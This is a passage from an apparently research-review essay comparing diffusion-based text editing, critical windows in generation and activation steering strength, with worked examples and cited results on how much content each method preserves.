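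EdiText's lead is also smaller on sentiment. When the editors made negative emails positive, ParaGuide reached an accuracy of 0.80 with a BERTScore of 0.881, compared with 0.77 and 0.879 for EdiText at step 200. EdiText did better at making positive emails negative. Lee and colleagues also asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well edits toward negative sentiment kept the meaning. EdiText averaged 2.78, Qwen 2.54 and ParaGuide 1.46, all below the midpoint of 3. But the EdiText setting in that comparison turned only 61% of the emails negative, compared with 72% for Qwen and 73% for ParaGuide, which made it easier to keep the meaning.

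### Why words give way suddenly

A slightly noisy pixel has a slightly wrong color, but a slightly noisy word vector still stands for the right word until some other word's vector fits better. With the quantities defined in *LLaCO* (2026), a rival word $j$ overtakes the true word $i$ once

$$\kappa > \frac{1 - a_{ij}}{b_j - b_i}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the size of the noise relative to the signal, and $a_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two words' vectors. $b_i$ and $b_j$ measure how far the noise points toward each word, and the rival can replace the true word only if $b_j$ is larger. If one rival has a similarity of 0.9 to the true word and another has 0.2, the second needs eight times as much noise to replace it, given the same difference $b_j - b_i$. Different words therefore disappear at very different noise levels. If "84" and "48" have similar vectors, the refund amount could be among the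 first details lost.

EdiText compresses a whole text into a few vectors, so the formula applies to it only loosely. But the underlying problem is more general. A small disturbance in the vectors can cause a disproportionately large change in meaning, which *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists among the basic difficulties of the approach.

Exact words are also hard to recover under heavy noise. Unlike a patch of even color in a picture, a variable name in a program has no neighbors that carry the same information. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes short programs to solve math problems. Each token is a vector of length 1, while the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{|V|}$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With 10,000 tokens, the noise is 100 times as long as the signal. About 30% of the programs failed because they used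 a name that didn't exist. A redesign that included revealing some tokens to the model without noise, at random times during generation, cut this to about 10%.

### Cutting off the end as a kind of noise

The averages in the EdiText table can't show whether each answer loses its toxicity gradually or all at once at its own noise level. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives some theoretical reason to expect sudden changes. It presents a theory of critical windows that covers both diffusion models and ordinary language models. A critical window is a short stretch of the generation process in which one feature of the output is decided.

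The same experiment works for images and text. You can add noise to a picture of a cat, let a diffusion model remove it, and check whether the result is still a cat. With a language model, you can cut off the end of a story about a cat, let the model write a new ending, and check whether the story is still about a cat. Adding noise and cutting text both destroy information gradually, and each degraded version depends only on the one before it. A small cut leaves the cat in the story, but if the cut removes the first mention of the cat, the model may write a story about a dog.

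The theorem is about groups of outputs. In an example from Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, the small group $S_{\text{init}}$ contains brown cats and the larger group $S_{\text{target}}$ contains all cats. The theorem measures how different two groups look by their total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Two noise levels matter, for a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

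- $T_{\text{end}}$ is the lowest level at which noisy brown cats look like noisy cats in general, so that their TV is at most $\epsilon$.
- $T_{\text{start}}$ is the highest level at which noisy cats still look different from everything else, so that their TV is at least $1-\epsilon^2$.

Theorem 2 then covers every noise level $\hat T$ from $T_{\text{end}}$ to $T_{\text{start}}$:

$$\text{TV}\left(p^{S_{\text{init}},\hat T},\, p^{S_{\text{target}}}\right) \le \epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

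The left side compares the edited brown cats with cats in general. $W$ is the probability of everything outside the larger group divided by the probability of the group. The bound means that noise in this range erases the color but not the species, so the model returns an ordinary cat of any color. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.017 if at least half of all pictures show cats and about 0.07 if only a tenth do.

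The proof adds up two errors. The first is the difference between the noisy brown cats and noisy cats in general, which is at most $\epsilon$ and can't grow when the same denoiser runs on both. The second comes from the denoiser mistaking a noisy cat for something else, which is rare as long as cats remain distinguishable. The 2024 theorem by Li and Chen covered only diffusion with Gaussian noise and required strong assumptions about the shape of each group. The newer proof requires neither, so it also covers cutting off the end of a text.

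For the refund reply, the small group could be curt replies that promise 84 dollars, and the larger group all replies that promise 84 dollars. A useful noise level would remove the tone but keep the amount. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a level exists, because $T_{\text{end}}$ can be higher than $T_{\text{start}}$. If the amount disappears before the tone does, there is no such level.

### Two cases worked out

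In the simplest case, the data form two round clouds of points with centers at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a spread of 1 in every direction. Suppose that noise shrinks the original by a factor $e^{-t}$ and keeps the overall spread of each cloud at 1. The centers then move to $\pm e^{-t}\mu$, and the clouds start to merge when $a = e^{-t}\|\mu\|$ is about 1, which happens at $t = \ln\|\mu\|$. The probability that an ideal denoiser returns a point to the wrong cloud is

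$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh(a^2 + aZ)\right]\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random number. As with the points at 1 and −1 earlier, the risk ranges from about 1.5% (at $a = 2.33$) to 42% (at $a = 0.43$). If $\|\mu\|$ is 100, the risk rises from 1.5% to 42% between $t = 3.8$ and $t = 5.5$. If $\|\mu\|$ is 10,000, it does so between 8.4 and 10.1. A greater distance between the clouds moves the window but doesn't widen it, and the number of dimensions makes no difference. Li and colleagues prove this in general form, with a window around $\ln\|\mu\|$ whose width depends only on $\epsilon$.

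The other case is closer to language. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that a mask symbol has replaced, and its noise level is the share of masked tokens. Li and colleagues consider two possible texts that differ in $h$ places. If even one of those places is still visible, an ideal model can identify the original text. When a share $t$ of the tokens is masked at random, the probability that all $h$ places are masked, leaving the two texts indistinguishable, is $t^h$.

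| Share of tokens masked | No trace left of a feature in 1 token | In 5 tokens | In 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |

This makes it hard to change the tone of a text and keep its facts. Tone usually shows in many words, while a refund amount may appear only once, so a masking level high enough to erase the tone will almost certainly have erased the amount. The same reasoning could explain why EdiText replaced so many words before toxicity began to fall, although its noise is of a different kind and its target label also counteracts any toxic words that remain. If all the toxicity is in one swear word, however, masking can erase it as easily as a number.

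### Experiments on real text and images

Sclocchi and colleagues looked for sudden changes in real text with a masked diffusion language model. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia, masked part of each, and let the model fill in the gaps, with 50 runs per passage at each masking level. For each token $i$, they recorded $\sigma_i = 1$ if it had changed and $-1$ if it hadn't. They then calculated

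$$C_{ij} = \langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle - \langle\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_j\rangle, \qquad \chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

where the angle brackets are averages over repeated runs, and $C_{ij}$ is then averaged over the starting passages. $C_{ij}$ is positive if two tokens tend to change together, and $\chi$ is roughly the size of the blocks that do so.

With few masks, only isolated words changed. As masking increased, the changes formed clusters, which grew to seven or eight tokens when about 60% of the text was masked and then shrank. The clusters in images, which the researchers measured on a grid of 7 by 7 patches, were also largest at an intermediate noise level.

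A peak like this is a sign of hierarchy, because changing one large feature changes all its parts together. To check this, Sclocchi and colleagues ran the same experiment on artificial data in which neighboring values are correlated but form no hierarchy. In that data, the blocks kept growing until the noise was complete. But the text experiment is weaker evidence of a change in meaning than the image experiment, in which the class of the picture changes at about the same noise level as the peak. Seven or eight tokens are roughly a phrase, and the researchers didn't measure whether the subject of a passage changed.

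The peaks at about 0.6 for both text and images may also be a coincidence. On the same kind of artificial hierarchical data, the class was lost at a noise level of 0.74 when the noise made every token equally uncertain, but at 0.3 when it masked tokens. A noise level that works for one kind of noise can therefore be badly wrong for another, even on the same kind of data.

How precisely a user has to set the level also depends on the kind of noise. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, proved this for collections of random strings with $d$ binary symbols each. With masks, the window in which the model identifies a string takes up at most about $\log(d)/d$ of the noise range. With Gaussian noise, or when random symbols replace the originals, it can take up about $\sqrt{\log(d)/d}$. For 1,000 symbols, ignoring constant factors,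 that is 0.7% of the range with masks and 8% with the other two. Chen and Wang were studying how to generate text in fewer steps, and real sentences are far from random strings. But if the result holds roughly for language, masking is the hardest of the three to control with a single level, because its window is the narrowest.

### Which parts of a text does a diffusion model settle first?

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) followed LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, as it filled in short Wikipedia passages over 32 steps. Each passage had 10 to 25 tokens, with 40% of them masked. At every step, a simple classifier used the model's activations to predict the part of speech, broad category of meaning, and exact word at each masked position.

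By the end, the classifier was right about the part of speech 60% of the time and about the exact word 16% of the time. Lu concludes that coarse information is available earlier and more reliably than exact words. But the word classifier had a much harder task, since a third of the test words never occurred in its training data. The curves are also almost flat, with part-of-speech accuracy already at 58% at the start. So coarse features are easier to read throughout, but there is little sign that the model determines them before the exact words.

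The order in which the model's predictions settled is more relevant to editing. Predictions for numbers stopped changing after 3.4 steps on average, nouns after 4.1 and punctuation after 5.0. Predictions that settled early were not always correct, however. Of the tokens that settled at the very start, 62% were correct, compared with only about 30% of those that settled between steps 5 and 9. If an edit masks the refund amount, the model may quickly settle on a wrong one.

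Lu also re-masked 20% of the tokens partway through and let the model continue. This lowered final accuracy most around the middle of the process, by 11 percentage points, and the re-masked tokens accounted for 99.7% of that loss. The loss at step 2 was much smaller, and most of it was elsewhere in the passage. These results are for one model and very short texts, but they suggest that late changes stay local.

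*DELA* (2026) makes local changes by replacing the single noise level with a trained editor. The editor chooses where to insert, delete or mask tokens and when to stop, and an unchanged diffusion model fills in the masks. The refund amount could then stay visible while the words around it change, which randomly masking the whole text can't guarantee.

### Left-to-right models lose endings, not details

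Most language models write from left to right, so adding noise means cutting off the end of the text. Chen and Wang describe these models as a special case of diffusion in which the corruption erases a text from right to left. The theorem on critical windows applies to them unchanged. What survives depends on the order in which the corruption removes parts of the text. Li and colleagues show that one can erase these parts in any order, and that the model then generates them in the reverse order. A cut removes parts by position, so it doesn't necessarily remove details and preserve the broad outline.

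They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which had to fill five blanks in a fixed format by choosing between a pirate and a ninja, a dog and a cat, and so on. They cut its answer at different points, generated 10,000 new endings and counted how often all the choices matched the original answer. The probability of a match rose in jumps, each at the word that settled a choice. None of the choices is more basic than the others, and the first is most likely to survive a cut only because it comes first.

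Li and colleagues also argue that a left-to-right model can have many more such decisions in sequence than a diffusion model. Gaussian noise shrinks all the differences between outputs at the same time, so there are few separate stages in their examples. A text can have a new decision at nearly every token. They speculate that this lets left-to-right models learn more complex hierarchies of features than diffusion models.

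In reasoning problems, a single step may make the final answer much more likely. Li and colleagues took 400 questions from each of seven sets of math and reasoning problems and had three models of about seven or eight billion parameters answer them step by step. They cut each answer at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On MATH, a benchmark of competition math, 42% of the answers from Llama 3.1 had such a window, compared with 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen 2.5.

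In one of their examples, Phi-3 tries to solve a problem about a sequence of numbers with a constant difference between terms. It treats the third term minus the second as twice that difference, when it is the difference itself. The algebra after that is correct, but the mistake makes the answer 16/5 instead of 2. Any new ending that starts after such a mistake is likely to rely on it, however fluent the ending is.

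Answers with critical windows were less accurate for every model and dataset, by 3 to 73 percentage points. This doesn't show that the windows cause errors, because they occur mostly on questions where the model was unsure, and it would make more mistakes on those anyway. A jump of more than 0.5 is possible only if the model was less than 50% likely to give that answer at the earlier cut. It can't happen on an easy question that the model gets right 95% of the time wherever the cut is.

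Cutting the refund reply after "We will refund" keeps the promise but loses the amount, the card and the date. A friendly sign-off is easy to replace this way, but a cold opening is not, because the cut would also remove everything after it, including the 84 dollars.

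## Does steering strength trade content for behavior the way noise does?

Steering strength trades content for behavior only partly the way noise does. Stronger steering brings out more of the behavior and keeps less of the content, much as more noise does in a picture. But more noise also makes pictures more realistic, whereas strong steering makes text less fluent and eventually repetitive. Weak steering can shift a model's tone with little loss of content, while the noise in EdiText replaced much of the wording before toxicity began to fall.

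### Dilution instead of destruction

Random noise destroys information because nobody can separate it from the original afterwards. Steering adds a known vector $\alpha v$ to the activation, so subtracting $\alpha v$ recovers the original exactly. If two refund replies are identical except that one promises 84 dollars and the other 48, steering adds the same vector to the activations of both, so the difference between their activations stays the same.

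The trouble starts in the later layers, which don't subtract anything. Most current language models also rescale a copy of the activation to a standard length before each layer reads it, a step called normalization. Suppose that the steering vector is at right angles to the activation $h$, and that $\alpha v$ is $r$ times as long as $h$. By Pythagoras, the sum is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as $h$. After rescaling, the original has a share of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and the steering vector a share of $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$:

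| $r$ | Share of the original | Share of the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The variance-preserving noise mix has the same arithmetic, since the squares of $a_t$ and $b_t$ also add up to 1. A steering vector with $r = 1$ shrinks the original as much as noise with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The steering vector shrinks the difference between the 84-dollar and the 48-dollar reply to 71% of its size if the two activations have equal norms. Noise shrinks that difference too, but it also adds random values that obscure it.

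Real steering vectors are rarely at right angles to everything worth keeping. If the warm replies used to build the vector also promised larger refunds, the vector would push the refund amount up every time, whereas noise would push it in no consistent direction.

### What happens at small strengths

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out the effect of $\alpha$ in a simplified language model. It has one vector for each context and a single linear step that turns the vector into token probabilities, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference between two averages. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the contexts that show the concept minus its average after those that don't. Steering then gives

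$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $c$ is the context. So each token's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on how typical the token is of the concept, and the total is rescaled to 1.

For example, suppose that only three words can follow "We will" in the refund reply, with $M = 0$ for "refund", 2 for "gladly" and 4 for "joyfully":

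| $\alpha$ | "refund" | "gladly" | "joyfully" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

As the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, the probability of "Gladly" rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern, because a token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average keeps rising with $\alpha$. The tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability. At moderate strength, the model can therefore choose among warm words, but at high strength it repeats the same extreme one.

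They also calculate the cost, measured by cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For small $\alpha$ it rises by approximately

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \, \text{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$, and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that can follow it. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the curve is flat. The behavior has no such flat start. In the refund example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in the two warm words together, from 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, but makes the increase in cross-entropy about four times as large. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that weak steering is cheap.

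Not all of the increase in cross-entropy reflects lost content. A model steered to be cheerful predicts neutral text less well even if it gets every fact right, so cross-entropy also penalizes the intended change, as pixel distance does in image editing.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven real models with twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength and rose as steering got stronger in either direction. Another language model judged how often the concept appeared in the output, and this frequency usually followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. In some of the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent.

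In real models, normalization also makes the output probabilities approach fixed values as $\alpha$ grows, because the steering vector eventually outweighs everything else. These values don't depend on the prompt, so nothing of the original survives, just as nothing survives at a noise level of 1. With $\alpha$ at 200 and joy as the concept, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". An image model that starts from pure noise still produces a normal picture, but a language model steered this strongly produces a string of words about joy.

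### Why the curves flatten

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured behavior and content separately over a range of strengths. For each question $q$, they had one answer that showed the target concept, $A_p$, and a matching one that showed the opposite, $A_n$. They defined preference and utility as

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(A_p \mid q) + P(A_n \mid q)}{1 - P(A_p \mid q) - P(A_n \mid q)}$$

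Preference measures which of two sensible answers the model leans toward, and utility measures how readily it gives either one. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose in a straight line at small steering strengths, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions before leveling off. Scaling small changes to the model's weights up and down in the same way gave very similar curves.

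The simplified model above explains the straight part, because there the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities grows in proportion to $\alpha$. But in that model it would grow forever. To explain the flattening, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary activations occupy a limited region, and that later layers misread activations outside it. They describe the loss by a factor

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

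with separate values of $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$ for positive and negative strengths. Utility is proportional to $D(\alpha)$, plus a constant. Preference has the form $(k\alpha + b)D(\alpha)$, again plus a constant. The curves fit very well. For each method and model, the average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was at least 0.94 for preference and 0.98 for utility.

A good fit doesn't show that the explanation is right, though. Xu and colleagues leave normalization out of their derivation, yet normalization alone can produce the same formula. With $\alpha_0 = 0$, $p = 1/2$ and $L = (\|h\|/\|v\|)^2$, the factor $D(\alpha)$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, the share of the original in the worked example. Preference then rises in a straight line and levels off, and utility decays, even if every later layer processes the activations correctly. So we can't tell from the shape of the curves whether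 utility falls because the content is diluted or because the activations are off-distribution, meaning unlike any that the model produces on ordinary text.

Utility is also a narrow measure of content. It depends on the probability of two prewritten answers, so it can fall when the model gives an equally good answer in different words.

### How far an activation can turn

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, controlling the angle and the length of the activation separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first checked where the models represent sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could recognize positive film reviews from the activations with 92.5% accuracy. Rescaling all the activations to the same length didn't remove the concept, since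 accuracy was still 92.4%. The classifier reached only 53.4% from the length alone, barely better than guessing.

They then rotated every token's activation toward the steering vector until the vector made up a fixed share $\gamma$ of it, keeping the activation's length the same. The table also gives the value of $r$ that produces this share when the activation and the vector start at right angles. Perplexity is measured on ordinary Wikipedia text and shown as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The last column averages the gains in truthful answers, positive tone and harmless text.

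| $\gamma$ | $r$ | Share of the original | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Gain in behavior, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 152 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

Most of the improvement in behavior comes by $\gamma = 0.3$. Beyond that, the damage grows enormously while the behavior hardly improves, and at 0.7 the behavior gets worse too. Individual models vary widely around these averages; for example, the multiple for the 70-billion-parameter model at 0.7 was 453.

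Dilution seems far too small to explain the rise in perplexity. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the original activation still has a share of 0.87, yet perplexity is eight times as high. More likely, the later layers process the combination poorly because it never occurred in training. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the steering share and the length fixed but rotated the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees. In a small set of runs, this raised perplexity by a further 22%, although the rotated part was still 98% aligned with its original direction.

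The effect of length is harder to explain. Making the steered activation 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.7$ and changed the behavior only slightly. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information. But a layer that normalizes its input computes the same update whatever the activation's length. The extra length may instead help because each layer adds its update to the unnormalized activation, so a bad update changes a longer activation proportionally less.

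Length also mattered much less for plain addition. Adding the same vector to every token gave similar results whether or not the activations were then restored to their original lengths. Plain addition barely turns activations that are already long, whereas the method in the table turns all tokens' activations to the same angle. Keeping the length constant therefore doesn't make steering safe, and letting it grow may help only when the turn is large.

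### The cost in correct answers

Perplexity doesn't show whether a steered model still answers questions correctly. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behavior, and the tool writes examples with and without it. The tool then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many separate features, to look for features that distinguish the two sets of examples. It sets new values for a few of these features while the model runs.

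The researchers drew three questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two Llama models had to reason step by step and answer all 171 questions in each of 14 styles, such as funny, empathetic or concise. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the wanted behavior.

| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
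| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that plain prompting gives the best balance, with 66% against Auto Steer's 46% on the small model and 87% against 73% on the large one. I agree if accuracy must not suffer. But on the large model, the prompt raised the behavior score by only 0.02, so most of its advantage comes from changing almost nothing, like image editors that preserve a photo by barely editing it. Some behaviors also had little room to improve, since an ordinary answer to an exam question already scores 4.9 for professionalism.

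The losses varied greatly with the behavior. On Llama 8B, Auto Steer left accuracy at 61% for concise answers, but reduced it to 33% for emotional ones, 32% for humorous ones and 25% for educational ones, which is no better than random guessing among four options. An educational manner hardly conflicts with answering exam questions, and prompting for it did no comparable damage, so the steering method looks like the cause rather than the behavior.

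It is less clear how much knowledge the models lost, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. A model that retained the knowledge but omitted the tag would score the same as one that picked the wrong option. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were right 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those rated 5.

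The study also tested only the tool's default strength, which gives one point on the curve for each model. A lower setting might have kept more of the accuracy.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compared five steering methods on chat models with up to eight billion parameters and found much smaller side effects on unrelated abilities. One set of vectors made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and another made them rely more on a supplied text that contradicted what they had learned. Fluency, MMLU scores and results on GSM8K (school math problems) largely stayed the same.

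Both studies used MMLU, so the choice of test doesn't explain the disagreement, but the kind of behavior being steered might. A vector that affects refusals has little to change in an answer to a geography question, whereas a humorous tone affects every sentence of the answer. The studies also differ in steering strength and method, so the 20-point loss from Auto Steer may not be typical of steering.

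### Facts invented to fit the tone

Multiple-choice questions can't show what steering does to the details of a longer text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and varied the steering strength from −5 to 5.

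Steering Llama 8B for sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 barely changed summary quality, as measured by overlap with reference summaries and by BERTScore. Above a strength of about 2, summaries from all the models got much worse. The models first invented facts that suited the tone, such as happy events that the article never mentioned, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering vector. Larger models tolerated more steering.

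The first stage is more dangerous for anyone who needs the content preserved. A repetitive reply is easy to spot, but a warm, fluent refund reply that adds a discount nobody offered looks normal. Image editing can fail the same way, since a moderate amount of noise can turn a dog into an equally convincing jaguar. Unlike more noise, which leaves the jaguar convincing, more steering makes the text stop making sense.

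The flat quality curve at low strengths is encouraging, but with these measures it doesn't rule out a changed number or a missing "not".

Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, because a summary can be made simpler by changing only its words, but making it happier calls for happier events. Toxicity barely appeared below a steering strength of 2, and above that the summaries quickly turned into loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which the vector has to overcome. Toxicity also changed late and suddenly in EdiText, but there the noise had to remove the old wording first.

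Adding a prompt to steering changed behavior more at a given strength. On Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a prompt shifted sentiment about as far as 1.5 without one. Adding the prompt also increased the damage at a given strength, but Braun and colleagues still found that combining the two at moderate strengths was the best compromise. The Auto Steer results conflict with this, because accuracy with both steering and a prompt was well below accuracy with the prompt alone. This may be partly because Sprejer and colleagues kept Auto Steer at its default strength when they added the prompt.

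### Why some models barely respond

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and light fine-tuning. The tests used four small models, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, also trained to follow requests. The models had to bring up one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, while responding to prompts like "Tell a story". In a separate test, they had to avoid toxic language.

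In the base models, the steering methods that got the model to mention the concept also made it much less fluent and much worse at following the prompt. One model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent and followed the prompt, but mentioned the concept hardly more often than without steering. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing toxicity, so a prompt is not always the better choice, even when it does less damage.

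Instruction-tuned models don't always resist steering, since Xu and colleagues steered them successfully. On the AxBench concepts, a vector made from the difference of two averages raised Gemma's concept score from 0.48 to 1.16 out of 2. A vector trained to favor one of two prewritten answers while keeping both probable raised it to 1.85. The trained vector also had a better overall score, which includes fluency and relevance to the instruction (1.65 vs. 1.06). So a better vector can improve both behavior and content, as a better image editor can, while changing a vector's strength only selects a point on that vector's tradeoff curve between the two.

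Macocco and colleagues also found that the perplexity of generated text is a poor check on fluency. Across their experiments, its rank correlation with the judge's fluency scores was 0. A text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the normal question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50. Repetition is easy to predict, so the worst failure of strong steering can look like an improvement. The share of distinct words in a text was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.81. This problem doesn't affect Aparin and Gaintseva's figures, because they measured how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote.

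### The same kind of steering on image models

If steering a language model works differently from adding noise to an image, the reason could be the method or the medium. Steering an image model helps separate the two. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) describes a small trained add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that changes the model's activations to produce an artistic style, without changing its weights. The add-on turns the prompt into a short code that determines how to scale and shift the activations. A single number, $s$, sets the strength, and at $s = 0$ the model works exactly as before.

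They measured content retention as the CLIP similarity between the pictures with and without steering. Style shift is how much closer the steered picture comes to real examples of the style. The results for Art Nouveau were:

| Strength $s$ | Content retention | Style shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.0125 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.0240 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.0449 |

Style grows roughly in proportion to the strength. The loss of content (1 minus the retention score) grows faster, from 0.026 to 0.069 and then 0.133, though not as fast as the square of the strength. In language models, this pattern lets weak steering change behavior with little loss of content. In all four styles that Wu and Summa tested, raising the strength always increased style and reduced content, with no sudden drop.

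*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a similar result for FLUX, a newer image model. As the steering strength steadily increased from 0 to 1, the cyberpunk and steampunk styles steadily became stronger and the pictures steadily matched their original captions less.

On SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, the trade-off was worse. Even at $s = 0.5$, content retention was 0.846, lower than at the highest strength in the table above, and the style shift was only 0.015. The curve still had no reversals, but most of the loss came before the first setting tested. A smooth curve on one model is therefore little help in predicting how much content a given setting will lose on another.

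The design may also partly explain the smoothness. Wu and Summa apply the steering mainly in the last denoising steps, when the picture's layout is set and mostly texture remains undecided. They also trained the add-on on real paintings, so it could learn changes that the rest of the network can handle. For comparison, they taught the model the same style with LoRA, which adds small changes to the weights. When they scaled those changes up too far, the style shift stopped rising steadily. Image models can therefore also collapse when a change is too strong.

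CLIP similarity is a coarse measure, so a picture can score 0.93 even if a house in it has the wrong number of windows. Small errors matter more in text, because one wrong token can change the amount of a refund. The language model also has to continue from that token, whereas a diffusion model keeps revising the whole picture until the last step.

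## Can noise-and-denoise editing repair a steered model's activations?

Strong steering produces activations that the later layers never received in training. SDEdit takes a similarly unnatural input, a picture with crude brushstrokes, and makes it realistic by adding noise and then removing it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to steered activations. This makes strongly steered text more fluent for a given amount of the desired behavior. But the paper's steering tests didn't check whether the text keeps its facts, and there are reasons to expect that it loses some.

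### A diffusion model for activations

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model to denoise a language model's activations, which an image generator can't do. They call their model a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They ran a billion tokens of web text through a Llama model and recorded the middle-layer activation for each token. The GLP then learned to remove noise from these activations the way a flow-matching image generator learns to remove it from pictures.

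People can't judge whether an activation is realistic by looking at its 4,096 numbers, so Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from pure noise and measured their Fréchet distance from real ones. This distance compares the averages and covariances of two collections. The generated activations were close to real ones, but a gap remained. For Llama 1B, the distance was 0.53 with the largest GLP, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For Llama 8B, the corresponding distances were 5.93 and 2.60.

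The correction works on one token at a time:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual, which gives $h + \alpha v$.
2. Standardize the result. For each of its numbers, subtract the average over ordinary activations and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Mix it with random noise at a noise level of 0.5, so that half of each number comes from the steered activation and half from the noise.
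4. Remove the noise with the GLP in 20 steps.
5. Undo the standardization and pass the result to the next layer.

Standardizing gives every number in an ordinary activation a variance of 1, so a noise level of 0.5 means a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, as it does for images with the straight-line mix.

Correcting every token takes roughly eight times as much computing as running Llama 8B itself, because the GLP for that model has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 20 times per token.

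### Which pushes survive the noise

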